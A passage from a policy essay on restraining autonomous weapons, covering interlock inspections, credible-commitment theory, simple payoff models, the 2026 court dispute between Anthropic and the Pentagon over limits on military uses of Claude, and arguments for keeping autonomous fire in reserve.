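Even with weekly visits, the interlock leaves a margin of only four days. The team rewires nine or ten turrets a day, so about 67 are ready when the inspectors arrive on the seventh day, and about 160 when the neighbour has finished responding. If 100 autonomous turrets are enough to worry the neighbour, the army needs only 10 or 11 days, and the warning comes too late for the neighbour to respond in time. Three teams could rewire all the turrets in a week. Inspectors should therefore ask how many electricians the army has, as well as checking the seals.

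The owner may also stop the visits. An army has an innocent reason to keep foreigners off an airfield under attack, so the neighbour can't be sure why the visits stopped. If it treats the stoppage as a violation and starts responding that day, it will sometimes mobilise against an owner who has changed nothing.

How much surprise matters depends on the weapon. Guns that cannot reach beyond 800 metres pose little threat to a neighbour, even if they suddenly start firing on their own, but thousands of attack drones that no longer need pilots pose a much greater one. The condition is hardest to meet for these drones, because most of them take their orders by radio and so cannot have a sealed interlock.

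### Acts that make a promise costly to break

Thomas Schelling, an American economist, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by visibly giving up some of its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes that it will fight. Schelling's examples are mostly about threats, but giving up options can also make a promise of restraint believable. The turret's owner could give up the option of letting it fire on its own by deleting the only copy of the targeting model, but the neighbour can't be sure that no other copy exists. An interlock gives up that option less completely, but the neighbour can check it.

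*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, distinguishes two ways a government can make its word believable. It can tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, for example by making a promise in public. Or it can sink costs by spending money now that it can't recover, whatever it does later. Fearon was writing about governments that want to show they will fight, but the distinction matters just as much for a government that promises to hold back.

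The model can include two more terms: the work and delay of undoing the protection, and what the state has already spent, and cannot recover, on making its promise believable.

- Payoff from switching on = gain − (chance of detection × penalty) − cost of undoing − sunk cost
- Payoff from staying off = − sunk cost

The sunk cost appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. A state that publicly scraps $10 million worth of equipment for autonomous fire gives some evidence of what it intends today, but the lost money won't deter it once war has changed its intentions. A cost of undoing does deter it, because the state pays it only if it switches the function on. With the wartime gain of 8, a penalty of 6 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, the cost of undoing would have to be above 5 to keep the function off.

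Tying hands works by raising the penalty for breaking a promise, so it depends on whether the audience would impose that penalty. In Fearon's account, the audience is the leaders' own public, which punishes them for backing down. But a public under nightly drone attack may well applaud a government that lets the guns fire on their own, so a promise to voters could fail to restrain the government in the situation it was meant for. A promise to a foreign ally is more likely to last if the ally has said in advance that it will stop deliveries when the records show unapproved shots, and if it is willing to do so to a friend at war.

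Spending on extra operators is also a sunk cost, but it is unusually useful because it is evidence that the army means to keep using people, and it reduces what the army would gain by doing without them.

### Whether a supplier can hold a state to it

A company that makes the weapon or its software might try to restrict how a state that buys it can use it. Anthropic, an AI company, tried this with the Pentagon, which led to a dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's main product, a language model called Claude, since 2024. Claude is not the fire-control computer of a gun, but the company's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using it for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans.

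According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products.

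The terms would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Neither side disputed in court that they were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The version for government users recorded risk scores for what people typed, but the company couldn't read them. Anthropic's own chance of detecting a breach was therefore close to zero, and it would have had to rely on leaks.

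Control of updates would give a supplier more power, but the courts' rulings are discouraging for anyone who hopes to use it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, though she also said the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

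By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The company did not need to intend harm, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A supplier that could hold the Pentagon to a promise would therefore give it a legal reason to buy elsewhere.

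War weakened the supplier's position. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". In September the court excused the lack of an earlier hearing partly because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

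Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. A win would protect the company from punishment, but it wouldn't oblige the Pentagon to accept the terms.

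There is a serious argument against such terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes for a think tank close to the Trump administration that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. No army wants a turret that its maker can stop during an attack, and an enemy who broke into the maker's computers could perhaps stop it too.

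Withholding a function probably works better than forbidding its use. If the Bullfrog's maker never delivers a version that fires without approval, a customer that wants one has to write it. Anthropic could not do the equivalent, because the Pentagon could put a general-purpose model like Claude to many uses. Withholding also works better on small customers than on the maker's own government, which can threaten to compel the company, as Hegseth did.

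### The case for keeping it in reserve

A defence planner could accept these calculations and still want to keep the function but leave it switched off. The realistic alternative may be no restraint at all, since the United States, Russia and Israel have refused binding rules. Small Wars Journal advises Washington against pushing for a total ban because adversaries might ignore it or find a way round it. Whatever happens in a war, a turret that waits for approval in peacetime will probably shoot at fewer light aircraft than one that is always in AUTO.

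Keeping the function in reserve may also deter attacks. If cutting the cable to the hut disables the guns, an enemy has good reason to start an attack by cutting it. An enemy who knows that the guns can then fire on their own has less reason to do so. Velez-Green made a similar argument about South Korea's sentry guns.

Poison gas is a partial precedent. Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks of it during the Second World War and did not use it against each other on the battlefield, probably in part because each expected retaliation in kind. But a gas attack causes injuries that a doctor can recognise, so each government could expect to know if another had started. A shot that nobody approved looks the same as one that somebody did, so a state that plans to switch its function on only after its enemy does may have to guess whether that has happened.

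Critics of the reserve reply that each side will guess the worst. Suppose autonomous fire is worth 2 to a state if its rival's function is off, and 8 if the rival's is on. The expected penalty is 5, from a 50 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 10. If *q* is the chance, in the state's own opinion, that the rival's function is on, the expected gain is

2 × (1 − *q*) + 8 × *q* = 2 + 6*q*

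This is greater than 5 when *q* is above one half. A state that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to have switched the function on will do the same, even if the rival has kept its word. The rival can reason the same way, and it will have better grounds for suspicion once the first state has acted. Schelling described this kind of spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

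The British debate suggests that states are already guessing at each other's behaviour, since Carns based his case on what adversaries would do. Small Wars Journal also suggests that states may adapt to reports like the one from Chasiv Yar without waiting for proof. This spiral is not inevitable. During the Cold War, each superpower assumed for decades that the other's missiles were aimed at it, yet neither fired. A neighbour may also not much care which mode a gun is in if the gun only shoots at drones over the airfield it defends.

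The reply is stronger for attack drones, because their owner has two conflicting aims. It wants to deter its neighbour from attacking, so the neighbour must believe the drones could be choosing their own targets within seconds, but it also wants to reassure the neighbour that they won't. A lock that took longer to remove would reassure the neighbour more but deter it less, because an attacker who broke the link to the drones would have hours or days before they could act alone.
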